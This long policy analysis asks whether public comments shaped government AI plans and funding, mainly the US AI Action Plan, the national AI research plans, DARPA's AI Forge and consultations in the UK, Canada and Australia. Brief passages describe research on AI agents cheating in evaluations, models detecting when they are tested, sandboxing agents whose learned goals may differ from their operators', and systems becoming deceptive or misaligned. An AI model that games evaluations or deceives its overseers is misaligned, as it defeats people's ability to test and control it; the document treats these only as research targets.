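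That leaves roughly two weeks between his arrival and a mostly finished draft. Ball said he had done most of his research for the plan before joining the White House, which he called a poor place to develop new ideas. Commenters submitted their comments before there was a draft, which research on rulemaking suggests is a good time. But they were too late to reach Ball while he was forming his views, unless they had already reached him through his reading and his friends.

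Dean Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that he had read "many, many" of the comments, and he praised the heartfelt letters from individuals. On the day the plan was released, he called the public's input essential, but he was writing a thank-you note and still worked at the White House. After he left, he told Statecraft that the value of the comments was "heavy-tailed," meaning that a small number were extremely useful, and gave the example of detailed, practical advice on power for data centers.

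His other example shows that a useful comment may achieve little. Commenters are advised to tell officials something new, and groups representing dairy farmers did, raising points about AI that he would never have considered. He wanted the plan to include a section on agriculture, but he dropped the idea because he couldn't find enough actions he was confident in and had no time to develop more.

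Ball's account is limited evidence. He wasn't there in the month after comments closed, when colleagues may have read them and written summaries that shaped the outline he inherited. People also tend to remember other people's ideas as their own. But he had little reason to play down the comments, since a former official risks nothing by praising them, and his remarks about prior research fit the short drafting time.

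### Other explanations for the interpretability item

One explanation is that Ball wanted it anyway. In November 2024, months before the RFI, he set out how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. He opposed most AI regulation, but 80,000 Hours quotes him as sharing some worries about where AI might lead. According to the summary of *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a September 2025 podcast, he thinks many measures against catastrophic risk also make ordinary products more reliable. Someone with those views would find interpretability research attractive because it addresses the risk without a regulator. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from 2026, he said he wrote the plan partly for officials who would later take advanced AI more seriously and reread it with that in mind.

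How Ball got the job may matter more here than any comment, because an essay that helps its author get hired to write the plan influences policy in a way that no comment on the docket can. Soon after the election, he published his recommendations for the new administration, and people who were about to join it contacted him. OSTP's leaders could look up his opinions before they hired him.

The national-security case for reliable AI is another explanation, and the plan's text supports it. Breaking Defense covered the DARPA item as a response to a military problem with generative AI, which can produce false statements unpredictably. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, had already warned in a 2021 report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, that Congress would not fund AI systems that people couldn't trust. Any drafter looking for ways to increase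 the military's use of AI would have come across this argument.

DARPA's own interests explain part of the item particularly well. The agency started a program to defend AI against deception in 2019 (ExecutiveGov). In January 2025, before OSTP requested public comment, DARPA published a notice seeking tools to find weaknesses in military AI (SAM Daily, 2025). On March 12, three days before the comment period ended, it invited proposals for a program that would build a team to attack the military's own AI systems and expose their flaws (GovernmentContracts.us, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, probably knew the agency well because he had been the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*).

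Those programs mostly concern robustness, though, and the item puts interpretability first. Of the item's three subjects, robustness is the one whose inclusion is easiest to explain without the comments. Outside influence is more plausible for interpretability and control, whether it came from comments or from Ball's earlier reading.

Agencies also had a say, because OSTP cleared the plan with them. Ball sent each agency the actions that concerned it and the paragraph explaining them, then spent about two and a half months negotiating the wording and winning over agency leaders. He has said that their feedback greatly improved the plan. Someone at DARPA, NSF or CAISI could have suggested the item or changed it, and a proposal that DARPA disliked would have been hard to keep in the plan.

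The last possibility is direct contact with companies and researchers. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had met hundreds of people from outside government, perhaps more than a thousand, while working on the plan. AI companies employ many of the leading interpretability researchers and could easily have raised the subject. Nobody has published a list of those meetings or an account of what people said in them. An organization can also use a good comment as the agenda for a meeting, and then neither side could tell whether the comment or the meeting influenced the plan.

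More than one of these explanations could be true. I think the plan would probably have included something on reliable AI for defense even if nobody had sent a comment. Comments might have affected the details, such as the choice of DARPA to lead or the decision to name interpretability and control separately. I give more weight to Ball's views and the agencies' interests than to the comments, because both were on record before the comment period ended and are consistent with what the plan says.

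### Why copyright and interpretability make a poor experiment

The 8,800 angry letters mostly failed, but it is less clear that the few expert comments succeeded. A large number of comments wasn't enough to put a subject in the plan, and interpretability got in without a large number. OSTP should therefore not be expected to rank topics by the volume of mail.

The second half doesn't follow, because the two subjects differed in nearly everything besides the number and quality of the comments. The creators' demands would have cost AI companies money, and those companies were lobbying against them, while interpretability research threatened nobody's business. Copyright disputes were before the courts, and new rights would have needed Congress, whereas DARPA can start a research program on its own authority. The president leaned against the creators, while the researchers could present their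 request as a way to win the race with China, and the RFI had asked for ways to do that.

On other subjects, the number of recommendations was a poor predictor of what the plan included. The figures for recommendations come from IFP, and most of the comparisons with the plan come from IAPP.

| Subject | Demand in the comments | Result in the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | About 95 percent of individuals' submissions, and many organizations on both sides | Not mentioned |
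| Infrastructure, including energy | 1,129 recommendations | One of three main parts |
| Export controls | 194 recommendations | Went further than commenters had |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organizations | A top priority |
| Federal privacy law | A frequent request from organizations | Absent |
| Interpretability | At least one cluster of recommendations, of unknown size | Its own heading, shared with control and robustness |

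The administration's existing goals fit these results better than the number of requests does. Infrastructure had both strong demand and official support, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But few commenters asked for action against "woke AI", which the administration already wanted, and the demand for privacy protections met little sign of official support. Expert comments can't explain the pattern either, because the organizations that wanted a privacy law or guardrails included many experts.

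A fairer test would compare two research topics that OSTP cared about equally and that no company opposed, where only one drew good comments. One such pair would prove little, but a few dozen, chosen before anyone looked at the plan, would be informative. This is feasible because IFP's database lists thousands of specific recommendations that a researcher could check against the plan's text.

A more direct test would be to search the organizations' comments for requests that combine interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA's leadership, then look for the same combination in Ball's essays from before 2025 and in DARPA's earlier notices. If it appeared only in the comments, the case for their influence would be much stronger. Settling the matter would also require OSTP's drafts from March and April 2025, which would show whether the item was there before Ball arrived and whether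 anyone had attached a comment to it.

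## Has the US plan for AI research followed public input, and did money follow the plan?

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan is the US government's main statement of the AI research it wants to support. The White House has published three editions, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, and has been working on a fourth. Officials asked for public comments before each one, so the plan looks like a natural target for a campaign on AI safety research.

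All three published editions of the plan made safety a priority without a mass comment campaign. Few people answered the requests for information.

| Edition | Comments closed | Responses | Time until publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | July 2016 | 161 | 3 months |
| 2019 | October 2018 | About 50 | 8 months |
| 2023 | March 2022 | About 60 | 14 months |
| Rewrite | May 2025 | 333 published | Still unpublished after 18 months |

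The first figure, which comes from the White House (2016), is for a request about AI in general, not about the research plan.

### How long-term safety got into the 2016 plan

AI safety was a small field in 2016, but the first plan took up some of its more unusual concerns. IAPP's *White House releases strategic plan for AI research and development* noted that one of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. Under that strategy, officials considered AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and called for research on checking such systems against their designers' goals, confining them during tests, and getting them to learn what their users value.

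The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on these problems, had sent OSTP a submission that summer. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) also describes a June workshop on safety and control that OSTP had helped organize. The order of events suggests that the workshop mattered more than the comments.

Officials had chosen safety and control as a topic and commissioned the research plan before most people could comment. OSTP announced its workshops on May 3, 2016. On June 15, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the White House coordinates research agencies, ordered the plan, according to NSTC's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which already listed safety and control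 as a workshop topic, appeared in the Federal Register on June 27. Replies were due by July 22 and could not exceed 2,000 words.

A general interest in safety and control could have produced a paragraph about drone crashes, so it doesn't explain why the plan discusses self-modifying software and learning human values. Those ideas could have come from MIRI's submission, from speakers at the workshop, or from the list of research priorities that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had circulated in 2015 with an open letter signed by many leading AI researchers. The influence of the comments is hard to separate from that of the experts because both groups came from the same small community. The experts probably got long-term safety onto the agenda and the comments reinforced it, but only OSTP's drafts could show whether a comment changed the text.

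Other commenters wanted less attention to these risks. Castro and New (2016), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned against "unfounded alarmist narratives" about AI in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. In a companion report, NSTC's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), officials took a middle position. In a passage that MIRI quoted, they concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. They still supported research on longer-term capabilities.

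### The 2019 and 2023 editions

The 2018 request was for comments on the existing plan, and NITRD (2018) accepted them for one month. AAAI (2018), the main association of AI researchers, commented on each of the 2016 strategies in turn. Asking about an existing plan favors continuity, since a strategy survives unless someone objects to it. The 2019 edition kept all seven strategies, including the passage on long-term safety, and added an eighth on partnerships with industry. Safety research thus stayed in the plan when the presidency passed from Obama to Trump, without an organized effort to defend it.

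The 2019 edition also had a link to the budget that didn't depend on public comments. The cover letter to NSTC's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) refers to an executive order directing agencies to prioritize AI research in their yearly budgets. The order applied to AI research as a whole, so an agency could comply without spending anything on safety.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, was one of the groups that asked for safety research in the 2023 edition. In its March 2022 response, GCRI quoted an earlier edition's description of value alignment as "an open research area" and agreed that the area was important (GCRI, 2022). The 2023 edition went further than earlier editions by mentioning existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks.

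There isn't enough evidence to attribute that sentence to the comments. Fourteen months passed between the comment deadline and the plan's publication, and ChatGPT came out during that time. By May 2023, prominent AI researchers were warning in newspapers that AI could cause human extinction, so officials would have known about the argument even if they had never read the comments.

### The 2025 request

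The Trump administration wanted to replace the 2023 edition. In a Federal Register notice on April 29, 2025, it asked how to rewrite the plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The notice's long list of possible priorities included "AI standards, security and reliability" and robustness in changing environments, but not interpretability or alignment.

Officials wrote in the notice that they wanted to focus on research that industry was unlikely to fund because it offered no quick commercial return. Safety researchers could argue that interpretability fits this description, although AI companies fund some of it.

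Form letters had almost no chance of succeeding. The notice asked each person or institution for a single response, ideally two pages long and with a name attached. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, the office removed "any duplicative or non-responsive submissions" before publishing 333 responses. The Federal Register page shows 350 comments received. If both figures count the same submissions, staff left out 17, or about 5 percent, for all reasons together. That would rule out a large campaign of identical letters, unless staff combined copies before counting them.

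As with the Action Plan docket, the published file can't show how many people supported a request, so a campaign that wanted to demonstrate public support would have had to do so somewhere else.

### Who asked for safety research in 2025?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the responses that included a request for AI safety research. Three organizations with some standing in Washington posted summaries of their responses. They are two think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. The table shows what safety research each organization requested in its summary and which terms it used.

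| Organization | Safety research requested | Names interpretability | Names misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS | Tests of models' security, reliability and capabilities; work on systems of many AI agents | No | Yes |
| CNAS | Robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability; methods of evaluation | Yes | No |
| MITRE | Engineering methods for finding and managing risks throughout a system's life | No | No |

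All three asked for safety research, but in different words. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, warning that more autonomous systems might become deceptive or misaligned. It also offered officials a new survey of experts on 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) argued that the lack of interpretability creates operational risks and keeps the government from adopting AI more widely. *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, by Garris, Robbins and colleagues, asked for "AI assurance" as one of four requests, along with new federal laboratories and tighter security for American research.

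These three are a convenience sample, so they can't be used to estimate the share among all 333. They do show that a search for the word "alignment" would badly undercount the requests. The responses are public, and two people could do a proper count in a week or two by reading and coding them.

Even a high count would be weak evidence of influence. The Action Plan came out less than two months after comments closed, and the government had already said in the notice that the research plan would follow it. The administration promised in the Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, to publish the new research plan and make interpretability, control and robustness priorities in it. If those three subjects do appear in the research plan, the Action Plan will be the obvious explanation.

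No new research plan had appeared by early December 2026, though OSTP had published other strategies. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security" among 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) noted that OSTP also promised a more detailed strategy for each technology. The one for AI may or may not be the same document as the new research plan.

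The 2025 request for public input has had one visible use. In the data and computing section of its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF quoted the notice's reference to "infrastructure support" for AI researchers. The quoted words came from the notice, which NSF itself had submitted to the Federal Register, and not from a public comment.

### Published documents and funded programs

A year after the Action Plan's release, the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked progress on each of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that by August 27, 2026, agencies had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine more. The auditors couldn't verify progress on the remaining 33 from public sources.

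Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because "completed" means that an agency produced the public administrative output the plan asked for, which may be only a document. An agency can therefore make progress on this measure before it pays any researchers. The Wilson Center found that departments had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and a weaker one on those that required appropriations, construction or agreement with outsiders. Most of its evidence consisted of guidance, requests for information, solicitations and program announcements.

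For AI safety research, the distinction looks like this in late 2026:

| Item in the Action Plan | Document | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness | List of research challenges, June 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round |
| New national AI research plan | Not published | None attached |
| Science of measuring and evaluating AI models | Draft guidelines and some test results | $10 million a year for the federal testing center, which also has other work |

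The White House has emphasized other parts of the plan. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in January 2026 that its three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Budget guidance is too general to help AI safety much. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing came first in the White House's research priorities for fiscal 2027. An agency can follow that guidance by funding faster chips instead of safety research.

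Government spending on AI safety research is hard to total because the yearly budget report, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*, sorts spending into broad areas of computing, and safety isn't one of them. The spending has to be added up program by program.

### AI Forge

DARPA, NSF and the testing center set up AI Forge to carry out the Action Plan's item on interpretability, control and robustness. It is the best evidence that a sentence in a White House plan can lead to a program.

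DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes research that would be familiar to AI safety researchers. It asks for ways to find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and for tests that a model can't game by detecting that it is being evaluated. It also asks for secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. The sandbox challenge assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy, because the goals it learned could differ from what its operators want. The stated reason for the research is national security, but much of it would be useful elsewhere.

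DARPA drew these challenges from the Action Plan, conversations with its authors, and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. It did not take them from a public docket, so a comment campaign would have had no obvious way to take part.

DARPA then issued its own request for information, this time to universities. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, each university could send one response, approved by its head of research or someone of similar rank. The responses were to "directly inform" the call for proposals. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses and presents them as proof of national demand.

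This request shares only a name with OSTP's. DARPA had money to spend and had already chosen the three subjects, and the respondents were potential applicants describing what they could do. By responding, a university could help shape the details of the competition and prepare to enter it, which is more useful to most researchers than a mention in a strategy.

The competition is small. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, explains how it works on its *About AI Forge* page. A university may submit only one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge, so if five of its groups want to study how to keep AI agents under control, it has to choose among them. A council then invites some teams to pitch their projects and selects the winners. In the first round, a winning team could spend up to $1.5 million over 12 months, plus computing costs.

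Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. Many AI safety researchers work at nonprofits, which would have to join as a university's partner and get approval. Lead researchers must also be US citizens or permanent residents.

At one point in 2026, the same page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a later, second set of challenges that adds a fourth subject, AI assurance. A new schedule was promised for October 23. Neither page names a winning team. AI Forge has clearly gone beyond a written plan, but there is not yet public evidence of the research it has paid for.

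Some of that research probably wouldn't happen otherwise, because universities can't usually afford to experiment on the largest models and the program gives them access to models and computing power. The case is weaker for robustness research, which DARPA was already funding before the Action Plan. DARPA also runs related programs. One of them, CLARA, covers AI systems that combine learning with rule-based reasoning and took proposals until April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. A researcher who wins an AI Forge award might otherwise have applied to one of these programs.

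### NSF and the Genesis Mission

NSF's most direct investment in AI safety came before AI Forge. In 2023, NSF opened a $20 million program on safe learning-enabled systems, meaning systems that rely on machine learning. Its partner was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was already one of the largest funders of AI safety research. The first research plan had called for such work more than six years earlier. NSF announced the program before the plan's 2023 edition came out, so that edition can't have caused it.

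The plan may have made it easier for NSF staff to justify the program, because it showed that the White House had endorsed the subject. But the timing suggests that an outside funder's offer to share the cost did more than another favorable paragraph in the plan would have.

NSF now helps run AI Forge, and NSF's *AI Forge* describes the same three subjects as DARPA does. But NSF's wider budget is under pressure. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that federal research funding overall would fall in 2027 and that lawmakers had questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. A university could win an AI Forge award and lose an ordinary NSF grant on a similar subject in the same year, in which case the new program would not have increased the total amount of safety research.

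The $5 billion in Kovac's headline is for the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort to speed up science with AI. The money, which will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, pays for AI as a research tool. Five projects at the University of Wisconsin–Madison range from fusion to critical minerals (UW–Madison News, *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI*, 2026). NIST is carrying out its part of the mission through centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

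Some of this may help safety indirectly, because scientists need to know when they can trust a model's output, and AI Forge has a challenge on that problem. But counting the Genesis Mission as safety funding would make the term meaningless. The mission shows how much money the administration can find for an AI research goal it cares about, even in a year of cuts.

### The federal testing center

In September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI, the office at NIST that tests advanced AI models, then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

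The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8. The Genesis Mission pledge is 500 times as large, but the comparison is rough because the pledge covers many agencies and perhaps several years.

The center had done a fair amount with this money. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described tests of whether attackers could hijack AI agents, and new research on how agents cheat in evaluations. It had also received about 400 submissions to a request for information on securing AI agents, more than NITRD published for the whole national research plan. NIST had held a workshop on how agents use tools and was planning guidelines on agent security. The people who asked for comments were also going to write the guidelines,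 so a useful technical comment could reach the writers directly.

The presentation also shows how an agency can describe older work as a response to a new plan. NIST listed its tests of agent hijacking under the Action Plan's call for better measurement of AI models, but it had published the first of those experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan. The plan could have influenced only the later experiments.

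By autumn, the center had lost two directors since April, one fired within days and the other gone after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in, the Associated Press reported. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings that embarrassed AI companies, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. OpenAI had asked for more funding for the center, so its troubles did not come from a lack of industry support.

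The center had also stopped publishing its research, according to the same report. In August, Congress began asking why the center no longer released safety results for certain AI systems. The Wilson Center cited several published evaluations that month as evidence that testing was going well, but the models it named, from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, were all Chinese. The Action Plan had specifically asked for evaluations of Chinese models, and those results are also the least likely to embarrass an American company.

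The center has not stopped publishing altogether. On November 24, it released a draft guideline on measuring "uplift," meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do things such as carry out a cyberattack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027. However, a guideline only explains how others can run tests, and Congress had asked for the results of the center's own tests.

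## What happened in other consultations on AI?

Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, Australia, Colombia, the United Kingdom and Canada each asked the public about some part of AI policy. Safety groups took part in at least two of these debates, but the best-documented mass campaign was about copyright, in the United Kingdom.

### Three small consultations

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared the American, Australian and Colombian calls for comment. They chose these countries partly because all three published the comments they received, which Canada doesn't do, for privacy reasons. They grouped commenters by how they described themselves and asked how and when each government consulted people, what background material it gave them, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who answered, and whether it showed that it had used the answers.

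| Consultation | Open for comment | Comments | Share from individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, open model weights | February–March 2024 | 326 | 74 percent |
| Australia, responsible AI | June–August 2023 | 510 | 36 percent of the 447 published |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | January 29–February 6, 2024 | 73 | 1 percent (most came from academia) |

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but that none responded substantively.

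Colombia's science ministry released a draft AI roadmap two days before the comment period opened and published the final version six days after it closed. That was enough time to read the 73 responses, but too little to rethink a national plan. The ministry told researchers by email that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked.

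Australia did more. Officials held 11 roundtables and an online town hall, which together had 549 participants. In an interim response in January 2024, they matched people's concerns to planned actions and replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. They also set up a temporary expert group on safeguards, which commenters had asked for. I count that group as a small substantive response, although the government may have been planning it anyway. Aaronson and Moreno still give Australia the same rating as Colombia, which seems harsh.

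The study looked for evidence from governments themselves that they had used the comments. Unlike Judge-Lord's work on American rules, it did not compare requests with final policies, so it would miss a good idea that an official quietly copied from a submission. The findings are therefore better evidence that governments explain their decisions poorly than that comments have little effect on those decisions.

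### The US inquiry into open models

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or modify the model, and the developer can't take them back. Outside researchers can then study the model closely, but other people can remove its safeguards. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to consult the public on these risks and benefits and recommend a policy.

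Aaronson's *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) studied this inquiry in more detail. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments, and a third of them were anonymous. Most of the individuals supported open models, though many also mentioned risks. Largely in line with their comments, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) then advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks so that it could act later.

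Their comments were probably not the reason. Companies such as Meta and Databricks also argued for openness, and NTIA presented its advice as a continuation of long-standing US policy on digital technology. The commenters were also a poor guide to public opinion. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favors stricter regulation, in which 23 percent of respondents supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent opposed it. The question's wording may have affected the result, but an official who treated the docket as a vote could have got public opinion backwards.

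Aaronson's claim that the report barely referred to the comments is fair for individuals, whose views NTIA never summarized, but not for organizations. NTIA says its findings are "based in large part on this feedback," and a single endnote quotes 17 comments, nearly all from organizations, on marginal risk, the extra risk that open weights create compared with closed models and existing technology. Marginal risk became the report's main test. While comments were still open, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk. Officials could also have found the idea in an academic paper that the same endnote cites. Still, this is fairly good evidence that technical information in comments shaped an official text on AI.

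Safety groups had less success with their larger concerns. MIRI (2024) wrote mainly about the danger of humans losing control of powerful autonomous systems. NTIA called that risk "as-yet speculative" in an endnote and said that work on AI agents was too preliminary for it to discuss the risk in depth. It quoted two other groups on less contentious matters. The Future of Life Institute had said that openness is a matter of degree, and the Center for AI Policy had said that open models lagged behind closed ones by about a year and a half.

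NTIA recommended federal support for safety research, including interpretability, through grants or access to computing power. But it advises the president and does not run the grant programs that would fund this research, so the recommendation came with no money. President Trump revoked Biden's order six months after the report came out.

### The UK reversal on copyright

In December 2024 the UK government asked for views on four options for copyright and AI. It said it preferred to let developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers, publishers and film companies objected that this would let AI companies use their work without payment, and that opting out would be impractical.

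The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most of them from the creative sector. Many repeated or built on template letters and survey answers that campaigners had distributed. Only 3 percent of respondents backed the opt-out plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Officials say they read every response individually, including those based on templates.

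In March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. Its stated reasons included the "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' policies. Governments seldom cite comments so directly as a reason for changing their minds. But ministers might find it less embarrassing to say they listened to the public than to say they gave in to Parliament and the newspapers.

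The campaign could also apply pressure through Parliament. While the consultation was open, the government was trying to pass a data bill, and members of the House of Lords, led by the filmmaker Beeban Kidron, proposed amendments requiring AI companies to disclose which works they trained on. The House of Commons rejected the amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the dispute ended in a compromise in which the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI by March 18, 2026. Ministers therefore could not drop the subject after the consultation closed.

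Newspapers also joined the campaign, and many national and regional titles carried the same "Make It Fair" cover on the day the consultation ended. Newspapers own a great deal of copyrighted text, so they had a financial interest in the result, and they could reach every member of Parliament. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) also notes lobbying by well-known names in the creative industries.

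No one can say how much the letters added to all this. They may have mattered most by showing that the celebrities and publishers spoke for thousands of working artists. The government could also give up the opt-out fairly easily, because some AI developers and researchers disliked it too, thinking it was stricter than the rules in competing countries.

The campaigners stopped a proposal, but they didn't get the stronger law many of them wanted. The government has not made AI companies disclose their training data and proposes to develop voluntary best practice with industry. The outcome resembles that of the Nature Alert campaign, which also persuaded officials to leave a law unchanged. Creators who wrote to the White House in the same months had no such bill to amend or official proposal to defeat.

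### Canada's "national sprint"

Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) spent 30 days in October 2025 consulting the public on a new AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants, 83 percent of whom replied as individuals. Participants gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of about six each. Staff used language models to sort the answers into themes, and people checked the results.

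It is hard to tell from the official summary what most participants wanted. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the summary doesn't say how many people held each view. ISED also kept the public's answers private, so nobody outside the government can count them. It did publish 32 reports from its expert task force. Geist (2026) compared those reports with the summary in *An Illusion of Consensus* and found that the summary hid disagreements. The experts agreed that people need to trust AI but not on how quickly or broadly to regulate it, while the government presented trust as a settled goal.

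ISED lists "ethical, safety-focused research" among the main themes, but this is weak evidence of public demand for AI safety groups' work. In the ministry's fuller account of the online answers, participants mostly wanted audits, certification, privacy protection and less bias. Assurance labs, which would test AI systems, come closest to AI safety research. The account doesn't mention interpretability or alignment.

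The most visible campaign opposed the consultation itself. In the open letter *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), organizations and academics protested the 30-day limit. According to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025), the Centre, 40 other organizations and more than 120 individuals signed, and they wanted the deadline moved to February 2026 and a more representative task force. The government published its summary in February without reopening the consultation. By then, civil society groups had started their own "People's Consultation on AI," according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026).

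Safety groups were also active, but mainly as experts. On October 21, during the consultation, AIGS Canada, a nonprofit that works on AI governance and safety, published *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), a white paper for federal leaders. In it, Tessari L'Allié, the group's founder, claims that the government adopted top recommendations from the group's 2023 and 2024 papers. Even if it did, officials may have had other reasons for adopting them. The group's *Our work* describes written submissions to federal agencies, testimony, and a coalition it formed for the 2025 election and later paused. Other safety groups may have asked supporters to fill in the survey, but ISED's summary wouldn't show this because it doesn't report repeated wording or who organized responses.

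ISED published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2026. The strategy promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute so that it can track new risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of AI models. The minister, Evan Solomon, writes in his introduction that the strategy reflects what participants said.

But Canada had already opened the institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, so the consultation can at most have helped it grow. The government also had its own reason to expand it. Solomon's ministry wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and argues throughout the strategy that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to the strategy. Mass campaigns try to give officials this kind of political information, but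 officials didn't need one to learn it.

### Australia's AI safety institute

In November 2025 the Australian government announced it would create an AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding. Safety groups had campaigned for one. Before the federal election that May, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter, signed by AI experts and public figures, asking the next government for an institute and a law on AI.

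The letter asked the Australian government to keep a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it and other governments said they would create or expand AI safety institutes. Later that year, Australia joined an international network of these institutes without having one of its own. Other members could see that it was late in creating one, and officials who attended the network's meetings had a reason to want an Australian institute.

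The campaign may have sped up the decision or helped secure the money, since governments fairly often break such promises, but the timing alone can't show that it did. The 2023 consultation is an even weaker explanation, because the announcement came more than two years after its comment period closed.

The safety groups didn't get the law they wanted. In its national AI plan of December 2025, the Australian government dropped the mandatory safeguards it had been considering and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. As with the American AI Action Plan, research and testing were easier to get than rules.

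### What the successes had besides comments

The three levels of success don't fit the British case well because the campaigners there weren't asking for research. The table lists what each government did, whether or not comments caused it.

| Case | Official wording | Funded program | Additional research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, open weights | Recommended safety and interpretability research | None attached | None traceable to the report |
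| UK, copyright | Dropped the preferred option | Not sought | Not sought |
| Canada | Technical research and evaluations | C$50 million promised | Too early to tell |
| Australia | A safety institute | About A$30 million | Too early to tell |
| Colombia | Draft roadmap largely unchanged | None linked to comments | None linked to comments |

Canada and Australia are the most encouraging cases for AI safety groups because both governments committed money. Neither had to be persuaded to do something wholly new, since Canada expanded an institute that was less than two years old and Australia created one it had promised to other countries. Neither decision is known to have followed a mass comment campaign for safety research. Canada also has Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI scientists, who have warned about AI's dangers for years and can reach ministers directly.

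Besides a mass campaign, the British creators had a bill that the government needed to pass, allies in the House of Lords, and newspapers with a stake in the outcome. AI safety groups could find sympathetic legislators, but no industry of comparable size depends on interpretability research for its income. In the United States, supporters of open models had large companies on their side and a policy tradition that already favored them.

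A better test of whether comments influence funding would be a country with no safety institute and no promise to create one, where safety groups ran a large campaign and then got funding. None of these five countries fits this description. In Australia and Canada, public pressure could still have helped by making it awkward for a minister to let an existing commitment lapse, but the records wouldn't show this.

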